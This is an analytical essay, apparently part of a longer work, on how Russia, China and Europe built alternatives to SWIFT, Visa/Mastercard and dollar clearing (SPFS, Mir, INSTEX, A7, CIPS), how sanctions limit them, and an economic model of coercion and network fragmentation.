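Russia's duplicate of SWIFT was much cheaper than its duplicate of GPS, and the threat that prompted it is easier to identify. In 2014, after European politicians talked about cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the central bank created SPFS, its own interbank messaging system. The EU began to cut Russia off in 2022. By then SPFS could carry messages between Russian banks, but it had few members abroad, and since 2024 American and European sanctions have made joining it risky.

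### Iran first, then Russia

SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks in March 2012, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Swift (2012) said it was acting on an EU decision, and its chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Before an EU summit that August, Britain suggested blocking Russia from SWIFT, according to Treasury & Risk's *SWIFT Won't Block Russia or Israel* (2014). The European Parliament then passed a non-binding resolution asking the EU to consider doing so. SWIFT protested that the resolution singled it out and interfered with its right to do business, according to Global Trade Review's *Swift “singled out” in expulsion call*.

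In October Swift (2014) said that it would not disconnect anyone because of political pressure and had no authority to make sanctions decisions. But it added that it complied fully with European law. This would have done little to reassure Russia, because the EU could force a disconnection by passing a regulation, as it had against Iran. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum where SWIFT's overseers, mostly Western central banks, shared information with the central banks of other large economies, but the forum could not block an EU regulation.

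The EU used that power on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, including VTB, the second largest. It initially spared Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, which handled many of Europe's payments for Russian energy. Sberbank lost access in June.

Counts of the banks cut off since then differ. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service reported 93 financial institutions in September 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025). Seven months later, Attack of the Fanboy's *Hungary and Slovakia blocked this EU sanctions package for months* (2026), a games website's summary of a Politico report, put the total at 70 banks. The lower number may leave out subsidiaries or institutions that aren't banks. The EU has kept adding to the list, and in November 2026 the European Commission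 proposed cutting off about 60 more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*.

### What SPFS carries

SPFS does the same job as SWIFT. According to the Bank of Russia, its members can send messages in SWIFT's formats, their own formats or ISO 20022, a newer international standard. A bank can therefore keep most of its existing software. It can also choose which members it deals with and which types of message it receives.

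A foreign bank can connect to SPFS directly or through a service bureau, a member that sends and receives messages on the bank's behalf. Direct members pay the central bank 0.8 to 1 rouble per message, less than two US cents. Service bureaus set their own prices.

Like SWIFT, SPFS carries messages and not money, so the two banks in a payment also need "mutual correspondent relations", according to the central bank. This is easy to arrange for a rouble payment, because the foreign bank can hold a rouble account at the Russian one. A dollar payment normally needs an account in New York, which a Russian bank under American sanctions can't use.

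No reliable figure for the cost of building SPFS seems to be public, but its fees give a sense of scale. The Ukrainian figures imply that Russian banks sent about 157 million SWIFT messages in 2021. If SPFS carried that many at one rouble each, it would collect about 157 million roubles a year, or at most about $3 million. Russia spent more than $400 million a year on GLONASS while it was rebuilding the constellation. The fees may not cover the cost of SPFS, but a messaging system is far cheaper than satellites.

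### Nearly every message at home

Before 2022, SPFS carried only about a fifth of messages between Russian banks. Most members did not yet need this hedge, because SWIFT still worked and reached everyone.

The disconnections changed that for the banks that lost SWIFT, and since October 2023 the central bank has required every Russian bank to use SPFS or a similar Russian system for domestic payments. In April 2024 the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament that SPFS carried more than 98% of messages inside the country, according to TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*. The state news agency's headline refers to transactions rather than messages, but the two are different because a single payment can need several messages.

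SPFS already carried nearly all domestic messages, so it had little room to grow within Russia. Traffic rose 23% in 2024 and fell 11% in 2025, leaving it about 9% above its 2023 level. The central bank said traffic fell because several large banks had temporarily moved their messages to its payment system, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026).

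SWIFT's Russian traffic has shrunk over the same years. Ukrainian intelligence counted 70 million messages in 2022, 24 million in 2023, 18 million in 2024 and 8 million in the first half of 2025. Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work, and the service described the banking system as completely isolated even though, by its own count, some Russian banks were evidently still sending millions of messages. The fall also overstates the loss of foreign business, because SWIFT used to carry many domestic Russian messages and the 2023 order moved them to SPFS.

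### Foreign members without names

In April 2024 Nabiullina said SPFS had more than 160 foreign members from 20 countries. By the end of that year it had 177 from 24 countries, out of 584 members, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System* (2025). The number of foreign members is less than 2% of SWIFT's membership, but it could be enough if they include the largest banks in Russia's trading partners.

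It is hard to tell whether foreign banks have left SPFS. Russia's central bank used to publish a detailed list of members, but hid it in April 2022. Total membership fell to 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026, but these totals do not separate foreign members from Russian ones. The fall could just as easily come from Russian banks closing or merging as from foreign banks leaving. Membership is also a poor measure of use, since a bank can connect and send almost nothing.

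Russia's central bank also hides its register of foreign payment providers and has extended this secrecy to the end of 2026, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia extends suspension of publication of data* (2025). The register had 24 providers at the start of 2022, four a year later and 15 at the start of 2025, so some foreign firms came back or new ones replaced them.

Keeping the membership secret protects members from sanctions but makes SPFS harder to sell. If a bank in Nairobi can't find out in advance whether its customers' suppliers use banks on SPFS, it will struggle to judge what membership is worth.

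Russia was still recruiting users for SPFS in October 2026, when President Putin urged African leaders at a summit to use it and the African Union's own payment system. He said this would protect their payments from "politicized interference", according to Interfax's *РФ призвала Африку переходить к альтернативным механизмам передачи фининформации* (2026). He also asked for more correspondent accounts between Russian and African banks, without which SPFS messages are useless. Russia has allowed foreign banks to open branches in the country since September 2025, but none had done so by the time he spoke.

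### Sanctions on the users

In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS. On 21 November the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, went further. *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024) classed SPFS as part of Russia's financial sector, so OFAC could sanction any foreign bank that had already joined or joined later. OFAC called joining after that date a "red flag" and said it was ready to target banks that did so more aggressively.

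A year earlier, in December 2023, a US order had let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's arms industry (Cleary Gottlieb, *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank, Continues to Target Russian Financial Sector*). A bank could screen out those payments and keep its other Russian customers. Under the November warning, SPFS membership alone was enough for a penalty, even if the bank used the system only to pay for wheat.

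The threat works because a bank could lose far more from being cut off from dollars than it would gain from using SPFS. Suppose a bank in Central Asia would earn an extra $1 million a year from SPFS and lose $100 million a year if the United States cut it off from dollars. Even a 1% yearly chance of losing dollars would cancel the gain. The Treasury can make the chance look higher than that by sanctioning a few banks.

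The Treasury also told foreign banks to be careful in dealing with any institution that had joined SPFS. A bank outside SPFS can therefore face risk from a partner that joined, and may drop that partner. Because joining may make a bank less useful to its partners elsewhere, the network effect works against SPFS.

Banks already under sanctions have little to lose by joining SPFS. The US Treasury reported that sanctioned Iranian banks had joined to stay connected. They add to the membership figures and may help Russia's trade with Iran, but they do little to connect Russia with other countries because they are shut out themselves.

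The EU has started to enforce its own rules abroad. In April 2026 it banned transactions with four institutions outside Russia, either for helping to evade sanctions or for connecting to SPFS, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’ energy trade loopholes*. According to the report based on Politico, they are in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan. In July the EU added a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions*. These few cases don't show how many banks quietly decided not to join.

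Much of Russia's trade has changed currency instead. Roubles made up a record 60% of its foreign trade payments in February 2026 and the currencies of "unfriendly" countries 13.1%, according to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026). Most of the rest is probably in yuan, for which Russian banks can use China's CIPS. Paying in roubles avoids the need for accounts in New York, but the seller then has to find a use for the roubles. The same problem arises with other currencies. Kaplan Panesh, a deputy in Russia's parliament, complained in NEWS.ru's *В Госдуме рассказали о создании альтернативной финансовой архитектуры* (2026) that Russia had piled up rupees in India that it could neither freely convert nor spend.

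### Mir, a duplicate that worked at home

Russia's card network, Mir, also dates from 2014. In March that year, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks that had come under American sanctions. The government responded by creating a national card operator, the NPCS, and from 2015 required Visa and Mastercard to route their domestic Russian transactions through it. The first Mir cards appeared at the end of 2015, and the state later required banks to use them for payments to public employees and pensioners.

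Even so, Mir accounted for only 25.7% of bank cards in Russia in the last quarter of 2021. Visa and Mastercard dominated the market when they announced their withdrawal in March 2022. Payments inside the country continued because the NPCS already processed them and could do so without the two companies. Russians' old Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops.

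Old Visa and Mastercard cards still work in Russia, which has become a nuisance for the central bank. Their share of the market had fallen to under 17% by May 2026, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026), and Mir presumably has most of the rest. The NPCS bears the cost of supporting the old cards and is using its fees to push them out.

Mir succeeded at home because the customer's bank, the shop's bank and the operator are all in Russia, within the state's reach, and settle in roubles. The 2015 order to process Visa and Mastercard payments locally was probably the most valuable step, more so than the new card. Russia took over the processing while the foreign companies were still there, so it did not have to replace millions of cards in the week they left.

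Mir has the same trouble abroad as SPFS. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign institutions about new agreements with Mir's operator, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting the cards within days. According to Klerk.ru's *В ЦБ раскрыли число стран, где принимают «Мир», но отказались их называть* (2026), Alla Bakina, who heads the central bank's payments department, said in November 2026 that 13 countries accepted Mir. She refused to name them, to protect foreign partners from sanctions. This makes the card harder to use, since travellers need to know where it works. Panesh had already named Cuba and Belarus. He also said that EU sanctions against the NPCS had applied since 25 January 2026, though these can have little effect on payments between Russians.

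### Trade without payments across the border

The American power to exclude has also worried allies of the United States. SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran lifted European sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although it had promised in 2014 to ignore political pressure. European law did not require the suspension, and the EU forbade its companies to comply with the American measures. SWIFT called the step regrettable and said it was acting to protect the stability of the financial system.

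France, Germany and Britain had promised Iran that trade would continue. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would let European and Iranian firms trade without banks transferring money between Europe and Iran. If a French importer bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios and a German firm sold €1 million of medicine to Iran, the French importer would pay the German exporter through INSTEX. A matching Iranian body would have the Iranian buyer of the medicine pay the pistachio grower.

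INSTEX could offset payments this way only if trade was roughly balanced. Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX did not handle, so Europe would soon have bought too little through the system to offset the medicine it sold to Iran. Large European companies had already left Iran to protect their business in the United States, and a new way to pay did not remove the risk to that business. INSTEX began with food and medical goods, which American sanctions largely exempted anyway.

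INSTEX completed only one known transaction, an export of medical goods from Europe to Iran in March 2020, although several other European governments joined as shareholders. In March 2023 the owners decided to close the company and blamed Iran for repeatedly blocking deals. Iran had long accused the Europeans of failing to deliver promised benefits. Both complaints may be fair, but INSTEX would probably have stayed small even with full Iranian cooperation, because it could not protect a European firm from losing its American customers.

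Russia's newest route, run by A7, a payment company linked to the state bank Promsvyazbank, uses a similar method. A7 keeps pools of different currencies in several countries, so a Russian importer can pay into one pool while its supplier receives money from another. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens with a value fixed in this case at one rouble. Petr Fradkov, the bank's head, argues in Sputnik's *Head of Top Russian Bank Details Revolutionary Payment System* (2026) that this violates no sanctions because there are no "actual cross-border payments". He puts the tokens' turnover at $140 billion. Nobody outside has confirmed that figure, and turnover counts the same token every time it changes hands, so the trade behind it could be much smaller.

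The Russian government is promoting A7 in Africa at a fee of 0.3%. Putin said of it, "Nobody can cut you off" (Sputnik, *Russia Showcases Payment Systems Operating Beyond Western Control*, 2026). He may be right about the tokens themselves, but a supplier in Ghana still has to exchange them for money it can spend, and governments can punish the firms that handle the exchange. In April 2026 the EU banned dealings with all cryptocurrency platforms based in Russia, and in July it extended its restrictions to 14 crypto services in Georgia, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus.

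## 2015 to 2026: CIPS and payments in yuan

Much of the trade that Russia has moved out of dollars and euros is now paid for in yuan, and a bank that pays in yuan needs a way to reach an account in China. The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) has provided one since China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, opened it on 8 October 2015. CIPS transfers money, while SWIFT only carries payment messages, though journalists often call CIPS "China's SWIFT".

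### Inside a yuan payment

Before 2015, a foreign bank paying in yuan usually sent a SWIFT message, and the payment then cleared through China's domestic system, according to Yicai's *China's Yuan Interbank Payment System Inks Deals With Six Foreign Banks* (2025). CIPS created a separate system for cross-border payments. Direct participants hold settlement accounts in CIPS, and indirect participants pay through a direct participant.

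Suppose a Chinese tyre maker owes 10 million yuan to a rubber exporter in Thailand, whose bank is an indirect participant in CIPS. The tyre maker's bank, a direct participant, sends the payment instruction to CIPS. CIPS takes 10 million yuan from that bank's account and adds it to the account of another direct participant, which acts for the Thai bank. That participant credits the Thai bank on its own books, and the Thai bank credits the exporter. The money does not pass through New York, where an American authority could stop it.

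The nearest American equivalent of CIPS is CHIPS, the private clearing house for dollars, as Euromoney's *China's CIPS trapped in Swift's shadow* notes. CIPS has its own message format, as *Infrastructural Geoeconomics* points out, so the Euromoney article goes too far when it adds that China chose not to build a messaging network of its own. But CIPS also accepts payments that arrive with SWIFT messages, and many foreign banks have never installed the software to translate the Chinese format.

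The best-known estimate of this dependence comes from a 2022 Bank of France report, which put the share of yuan payments using SWIFT messages at about 80%, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Euro’s share of international transactions is likely smaller than it looks*. The share has probably fallen since. Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* describes a shift away from SWIFT since 2024 as more banks became direct participants. But FXC Intelligence (2025), a payments research firm, still found that CIPS relied on SWIFT for a large proportion of its transactions, and FXC Intelligence (2026) repeated this. Nobody seems to have published a newer percentage. In March 2025 SWIFT signed a memorandum with CIPS on working together.

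If SWIFT cut off China's banks, direct participants in CIPS could switch to CIPS messages fairly quickly, but many indirect participants could not. As long as a payment uses a SWIFT message, governments with access to SWIFT's data may be able to see the payment, even if they cannot block it.

### A wider yuan or insurance

China had two plausible reasons to build CIPS: to get foreigners to use the yuan more, and to protect itself against American sanctions. Euromoney dates the project to 2015, a year after the first sanctions on Russia over Crimea. That timing is weak evidence of motive, because the system opened in October 2015 with 19 direct participants and must have been in preparation for some time.

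Judging by its design, CIPS looks more like an attempt to make the yuan cheaper and easier to use abroad than a defence against losing SWIFT. Most foreign banks would use it by sending SWIFT messages, an arrangement that a government mainly afraid of losing SWIFT in 2015 would hardly have chosen. That aim also fits the Chinese leadership's later talk of a "powerful" currency.

China's interest in CIPS as insurance against exclusion seems to have grown with the use of sanctions. Mukherjee's *China uses West Asia conflict to advance yuan's global payments debut* traces Beijing's discomfort to CHIPS, the US clearing system for dollar payments. All CHIPS members have American offices and answer to American law, and US prosecutors built their fraud case against Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese firm Huawei, on dollar payments that had passed through the system. Chinese writers now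 discuss this risk openly. Greene's *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* (2026) cites a commentary that argued yuan channels would protect energy supplies if China lost access to dollar settlement in "extreme cases". The commentary came from an outlet affiliated with China's foreign ministry. According to the csloh newsletter, the economist Lian wants China to expand CIPS as one of several defences against sanctions.

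Chorzempa (2026) testified to the commission that advises the US Congress on China that Chinese experts tend to regard a break with the dollar as unfeasible in the near term, even with CIPS, and advise complying with sanctions to avoid becoming a target.

In practice, the two motives mostly support the same policy. CIPS protects only payments in yuan, so it would not help a Chinese refinery whose Saudi supplier insisted on dollars. The more foreigners accept yuan, the more of China's trade CIPS can protect. Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* reports that Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, told Bloomberg that growing membership may matter more than annual traffic, because payments can then move to CIPS when they need to.

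### Ten years of traffic

CIPS has grown about fortyfold since 2016, its first full year.

| Year | Value (trillion yuan) | Transactions (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 4 | about 0.6 |
| 2021 | about 80 | about 3 |
| 2023 | about 122 | about 6.6 |
| 2024 | 175 | 8.2 |
| 2025 | 180 | about 8 |
| January to October 2026 | 183 | not available |

The 2024 figures come from Light (2025), *Turning Chinese*, and those for 2016 and 2023 are calculated from growth rates given by Light and Bloomberg. The 2025 value is from The Straits Times' *China’s plan to make renminbi a global currency enters faster phase*. The 2025 number of transactions is estimated from monthly counts in *China CIPS Monthly Transaction Statistics*.

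The value of payments through CIPS rose only about 3% in 2025, after rising 43% in 2024. Light had forecast a 23% rise. Dariusz Kowalczyk, a strategist at the Spanish bank BBVA, attributed the slowdown partly to the exceptional growth of 2024. He also thought CIPS might already have won over the easiest markets and the Chinese firms strong enough to persuade foreign partners to accept yuan.

Payments for goods make up only a small part of this traffic. The central bank's *RMB Internationalization Report* (2025) puts China's goods trade settled in yuan at 12.4 trillion yuan in 2024, or 27.2% of all its goods trade. Even if all of these payments had gone through CIPS, they would have made up only 7% of its total. The rest must be mainly financial, such as purchases of shares and bonds and transfers between banks. The average CIPS transaction that year was worth 21 million yuan, about $3 million.

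Average daily traffic on CIPS rose by nearly half after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, from about 620 billion yuan in February to 920.5 billion in March. It fell to 673.9 billion in May and recovered to 827.9 billion in June. The busiest day, at 1.22 trillion yuan ($178.5 billion), was in March according to Onat's *Russia and Iran Pivot from SWIFT to China's CIPS* (2026), but in April according to most other sources. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping wants a powerful currency. America’s war has helped* reports more than 1.2 trillion on 2 April, and Newspim's *위안화 국제화 급물살, 하루 결제액 260조원 돌파...환율도 강세 지속* reports 1.22 trillion and 42,000 transactions on 8 April. March was the busiest month up to then, which may explain the disagreement.

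Steil, in *What the Iran War Tells Us About the Dollar's Vulnerability*, interprets the jump as sanctions avoidance. Iran was reportedly demanding tolls in yuan from ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington was threatening anyone who helped Iran. He argues that payments normally made in dollars therefore moved to CIPS, then moved back after the ceasefire of 7 April. He adds that shares in CNPC Capital, majority owner of a Chinese bank under American sanctions, rose and fell at the same times.

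Judging by Greene's figures, much of the jump probably came from investors moving money in every currency during a crisis. Hong Kong's clearing system for dollars handled 31% more in March than in February, and its system for euros 26% more. Firms avoiding the dollar would not have increased dollar clearing. Cross-border purchases and sales of Chinese shares, bonds and similar investments were also 40% above their 2025 monthly average in March. Tolls and oil payments must account for some of the increase, but they are too small to account for all of it.

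The fall did not last. CIPS handled 120.3 trillion yuan in 5.2 million transactions from January to July, according to HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區*, and 182.8 trillion from January to the end of October, according to Bloomberg. If the two figures are comparable, CIPS averaged almost 21 trillion a month from August to October. The March total was about 19 trillion, based on 920.5 billion a day over 21 working days.

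### CIPS beside CHIPS

CHIPS is the right comparison for CIPS because both settle payments between banks. Greene puts the CHIPS average at $2.014 trillion a day in 2025. CIPS averaged about 680 billion yuan a day that year, or roughly $95 billion, which is less than 5% of the CHIPS average. On its record day, CIPS reached only 9% of an average day at CHIPS.

Yuan payments also clear in Hong Kong through RMB CHATS, the city's own system, which connects to CIPS. RMB CHATS averaged $350 billion a day in 2025, more than three times as much as CIPS. Its traffic from March to June 2026 was 24% lower than in the same months of 2024. Since CIPS lets foreign banks clear directly in mainland China, some of its growth may be business that used to clear in Hong Kong.

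In SWIFT's figures, the yuan's share of payments by value peaked at 4.7% in July 2024 and was only 2.95% in October 2026, when it ranked fifth, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT в октябре достигла исторического минимума* (2026). The dollar had 51.3%, the euro 20.82% and the pound 7.02%.

Chinese officials object that SWIFT's figures omit yuan payments made without its messages. Pan Gongsheng, the central bank's governor, said in 2025 that the yuan was already the world's third payment currency, according to 聯合新聞網's *美元全球支付占比50.5%創新高 人民幣降至2.7%*. The objection is fair, but counting CIPS payments alone would not make the yuan third. Newspim estimates that SWIFT messages carry $5 trillion to $7 trillion in payments a day. At $5 trillion, the yuan's share would be worth about $148 billion. Adding all of CIPS's March traffic, $134 billion a day, on the assumption that SWIFT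 had counted none of it, would raise the share to 5.5%, still behind the pound. Adding Hong Kong's clearing as well would put the yuan third, but a fair ranking would then have to include clearing systems for other currencies, such as CHIPS.

The yuan does better in trade finance, the loans and guarantees that banks provide to importers and exporters. Its share reached about 8% in March 2026 and passed the euro's for the first time, according to a European Central Bank report summarized in ECO's *Renminbi ultrapassa euro no comércio mundial pela primeira vez* (2026). The report attributes this to growing Chinese exports, which give China more influence over the currency used for payment.

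### Who joined, and why

CIPS grew from 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at its launch to 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants, in 124 countries and regions, at the end of 2025 (Zhou, 2026, *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS*). By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants (People's Daily Online, 2026). Its operator also counts about 5,300 banks in 192 countries that the system can reach through these participants. Most of those banks have no CIPS account and have not joined the system, either directly or indirectly.

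Most indirect members are still in Asia. In early 2026, 35% were in mainland China, down from 43% six years earlier, and another 38% were elsewhere in Asia. Europe had 17% and Africa 5%.

After Western governments began disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, direct membership of CIPS rose from 75 to nearly 200 within four years, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Pushes Renminbi Globalization to Reduce Dollar Dependence*. Few of the banks publicly known to have joined had been sanctioned, although the growth looks like a reaction to sanctions. In June 2025 Standard Bank of South Africa, the African Export-Import Bank, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Kyrgyzstan's Eldik Bank and Singapore's United Overseas Bank signed agreements, and Bangkok Bank held a ceremony to mark its entry. Eleven more foreign banks signed on 8 September 2026, according to CRI's *위안화 국경간 결제 시스템(CIPS), 11개 외국계 은행과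 계약 체결* (2026). All of these banks have reason enough to join because their customers trade with China, though some may also want a hedge against sanctions.

Russia is the clearest case of a country turning to the yuan because of sanctions. Some of its banks use CIPS, and its oil and gas exporters rely heavily on yuan and roubles. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Learning Lessons from Russian Response to Financial War* reports that Chinese analysts credit the yuan with helping Russia finance its trade and preserve its reserves. But by March 2026, according to Greene, Russian banks did not have enough yuan to meet customers' demand. They could no longer borrow dollars or euros, and China limits how much yuan leaves the country.

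Iran's use of CIPS is much harder to establish. China buys more than 80% of Iran's seaborne oil exports and pays mainly in yuan, but this does not show that the payments go through CIPS. *Iran war widens the oil-fueled petroyuan corridor* (Chandler, 2026) states that they do. However, the Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran's toll booth* (2026) found no direct proof in the CIPS data, and suggests that any Iranian payments would pass indirectly through Chinese banks or banks in third countries. Much of the oil money stays in China in controlled accounts, often at medium-sized banks with few dollar connections, and is used to pay Chinese contractors or buy Iran's imports. Transfers between two accounts in China do not need a cross-border system.

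Industry experts cited by the European Central Bank said that some ships paid tolls in yuan through CIPS, or in cryptocurrency, to pass through the Strait of Hormuz in March and April 2026.

### The rules of December 2025

On 26 December 2025 the central bank announced new rules for CIPS, which took effect on 1 February 2026 and replaced the 2018 version. Xinhua's *China revises rules for cross-border RMB payment system* (2025) presents them as routine, with clearer provisions on opening accounts, who owns the money in them and queued payments. Two other changes could matter more to foreign banks.

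The first change affects foreign direct participants, which need another member to hold their funds. This used to be a bank in China, but they can now choose any qualified direct participant, including one abroad. Ju Jiandong, a finance professor at Tsinghua University, expects this to make joining CIPS considerably easier.

CIPS can now also settle both sides of a currency exchange at once. If a bank in Dubai sells yuan for dollars, it may hand over the yuan hours before the dollars arrive in New York, and it loses the money if the buyer fails before then. Under simultaneous settlement, both transfers go through or neither does. Greene notes that a sizeable share of trades between yuan and other currencies probably still carries this risk, which makes the yuan less attractive for payments.

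Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* describes the new rules as a sign that Beijing wants CIPS to become a broader platform for payments in several currencies. That may be true, but settling the dollar side of a trade still requires access to dollars, which the United States controls.

### Capital controls

China's restrictions on moving money in and out of the country limit CIPS more than any technical shortcoming. A foreign exporter paid in yuan can spend it on Chinese goods, leave it in a bank in Hong Kong or another offshore centre, or exchange it. Investing it in China is much harder. In mid-2025 foreigners held about $1 trillion of shares and bonds in mainland China, according to Greene, compared with $19.84 trillion of American shares and $13.84 trillion of long-term American debt.

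Most foreign firms therefore avoid holding yuan for long. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the central bank, has said they often buy it shortly before a payment is due. They buy it mainly with dollars, which were on one side of 96% of institutional yuan trades in 2025, up from 94% in 2022. A firm that already has to use dollars has little reason to pay in yuan instead. Washington also keeps considerable influence over yuan payments, because the yuan is worth less to foreigners if they cannot readily exchange it for dollars.

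Iran has given up as much as 30% to 50% of the market price of its oil to get this convertibility, according to reports cited by Greene, taking dollars and euros though it can already sell the oil for yuan. Convertibility matters less to countries that buy a lot from China, such as Malaysia, which settled more than a quarter of its trade with China in the two countries' own currencies by late 2025. The big Gulf oil exporters also buy many Chinese goods, but they have less reason to hold yuan because they peg their currencies to the dollar.

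China has tried to supply yuan to other countries without opening its markets, mainly by lending it to their central banks through swap lines. Outstanding loans rose by 41% between September 2025 and March 2026. But the borrowers have mostly been countries short of foreign currency or struggling with debt, and some have exchanged the yuan for dollars.

Loosening capital controls would help CIPS but expose China to sudden flows of money. Foreign investors sold Chinese bonds for eleven months in a row up to March 2026, and their holdings in the main bond market shrank by nearly 30%. If Chinese savers could also move their money abroad freely, far more might leave. Petry (2025), in *A State-led Financial Empire*, writes that China long put stability at home before a global role for the yuan, and officials still tend to do so. In April 2026 Zhou said there was a "golden window of opportunity"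 to ease the controls. The country's top foreign exchange regulator has promised only to "explore" doing so, and a former senior official at the same agency expects any change to be "prudent and gradual".

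## 2019 to 2026: did the duplicates weaken the power to exclude?

Russia, China and the European Union now have fallback systems, but scholars disagree about how much power the controllers of the original networks have lost as a result. Some expect each use of that power to drive more users away. Others think network effects will keep most users from leaving, because a bank gains little by leaving SWIFT or the dollar on its own.

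American officials have long worried about driving users away. In a 2016 speech quoted in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025), the Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, warned that "overuse" of sanctions could threaten the central role of American finance. The political scientist Daniel McDowell argues in *Bucking the Buck* (2023) that the more Washington uses the dollar as a weapon, the more its adversaries will move their business into other currencies. Nölke (2022), writing soon after the EU disconnected Sberbank from SWIFT, similarly argued that such sanctions encourage Russia and China to roll out alternatives.

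By contrast, Sharaf and Shahen conclude from research on Russia that a country pushed out of SWIFT cannot easily build a replacement. SWIFT is also only part of what would need replacing. In slides prepared for the European Central Bank, Vansteenkiste (2025) concludes that global payments rely on Western infrastructure, listing Visa and Mastercard, SWIFT, and the American and European clearing and settlement systems.

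### A model of threats and substitutes

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, attribute both the power to exclude and countries' efforts to escape it to network effects. In their basic model, one dominant country (the "hegemon") sells a financial service to banks in many other countries, each of which also has a home service that only its own banks use. The hegemon's service improves as more banks worldwide use it, while a home service improves only as more domestic banks use it.

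Each government first decides whether to tax, subsidize or restrict its banks' use of the two services. The hegemon then tells every foreign bank to pay a sum of money and use the services as instructed, or lose access to the hegemon's service. The payment can also stand for a political concession. Finally, the banks do business.

Let *V* be a bank's profit when it can use both services, and *V*° its profit if it has only the home service. The bank will accept a demand for a payment *T* as long as

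*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

so the most the hegemon can take is *V* − *V*°. This gap measures its power. The hegemon can widen the gap by making its own service more valuable or the home service less so, and in the model it does both. It pushes foreign banks to use its service more than would be best for the world, and discourages them from using their own. Intelsat's early ban on regional satellite systems and the American threat to sanction banks that join SPFS both worked in the same direction, by making the alternative worse.

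Suppose each country's banks earn $100 million a year using both the hegemon's service and a home service. A bank that lost the hegemon's service would keep only half its profit, because the home service is small and poor while everyone else in the country uses the hegemon's. The hegemon can therefore take $50 million from each country. A government that foresees this can ban the hegemon's service and subsidize the home one. The home service improves once all the country's banks use it, and they earn $65 million. That is more than the $50 million they would have kept, so the government imposes the ban.

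Every other government reasons the same way, so each country ends up with $65 million instead of sharing in a system that produces $100 million, and the hegemon gets nothing. Each ban also makes the shared service less useful to the countries still on it, so they have less to lose by leaving. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

In the model, governments also underuse a shared network even when nobody threatens them. A planner acting for the whole world would subsidize each service by *ξ*/(1 + *ξ*) of its price, where *ξ* is the strength of the service's network effect. If *ξ* is 0.25, the subsidy is a fifth of the price. A single government gives this subsidy to its home service but none to the foreign one, because almost all the benefit would go to other countries. The result is somewhat worse than the planner's, but still better for every country than a world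 of bans.

A complete ban follows from the harsh assumption that the hegemon always takes the whole gap. In the more general version, governments shift only part of their business to home services. The model also has a single hegemon, so a threatened country cannot turn to a rival power's network. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that the model does not explain where the hegemon's control comes from, and looks for the source in the structure of the world trade network.

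Russia's experience supports the claim that a shared network crowds out a domestic alternative. Before 2022, the government promoted both SPFS and Mir, but SPFS carried only about a fifth of domestic bank messages and Mir had about a quarter of bank cards. A satellite navigation system doesn't become more useful to each user as more people join, so Europe paid for Galileo in taxes but kept all the benefits of GPS.

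### What a promise is worth

The hegemon in this example would be better off if it could promise to take less. If it commits to taking no more than a fifth of what foreign banks earn, governments let their banks use the shared service about as much as they would if nobody could coerce them, and each country's banks earn $90 million. The hegemon gets $18 million of that and the country keeps $72 million, which is more than the $65 million it could earn under a ban.

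| Situation | Each country keeps ($m) | Hegemon gets from each ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemon takes all it can, and governments do nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Every government bans the shared service | 65 | 0 |
| Hegemon promises to take no more than a fifth | 72 | 18 |
| No country can coerce another | 90 | 0 |

The promised share has to be small. If the hegemon took 30%, each country would keep only $63 million, and governments would go back to their bans. Clayton and colleagues suggest that organizations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can serve as such promises, and that a powerful state may benefit from rules that bind only itself.

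Once other countries depend on the service, the dominant country can gain by breaking its promise to keep it open to them. Washington made one promise harder to break by leaving Selective Availability out of new GPS satellites, but Europe and China went on building their own systems. In 2014 SWIFT promised to resist political pressure, but it kept that promise only until the American sanctions on Iran in 2018.

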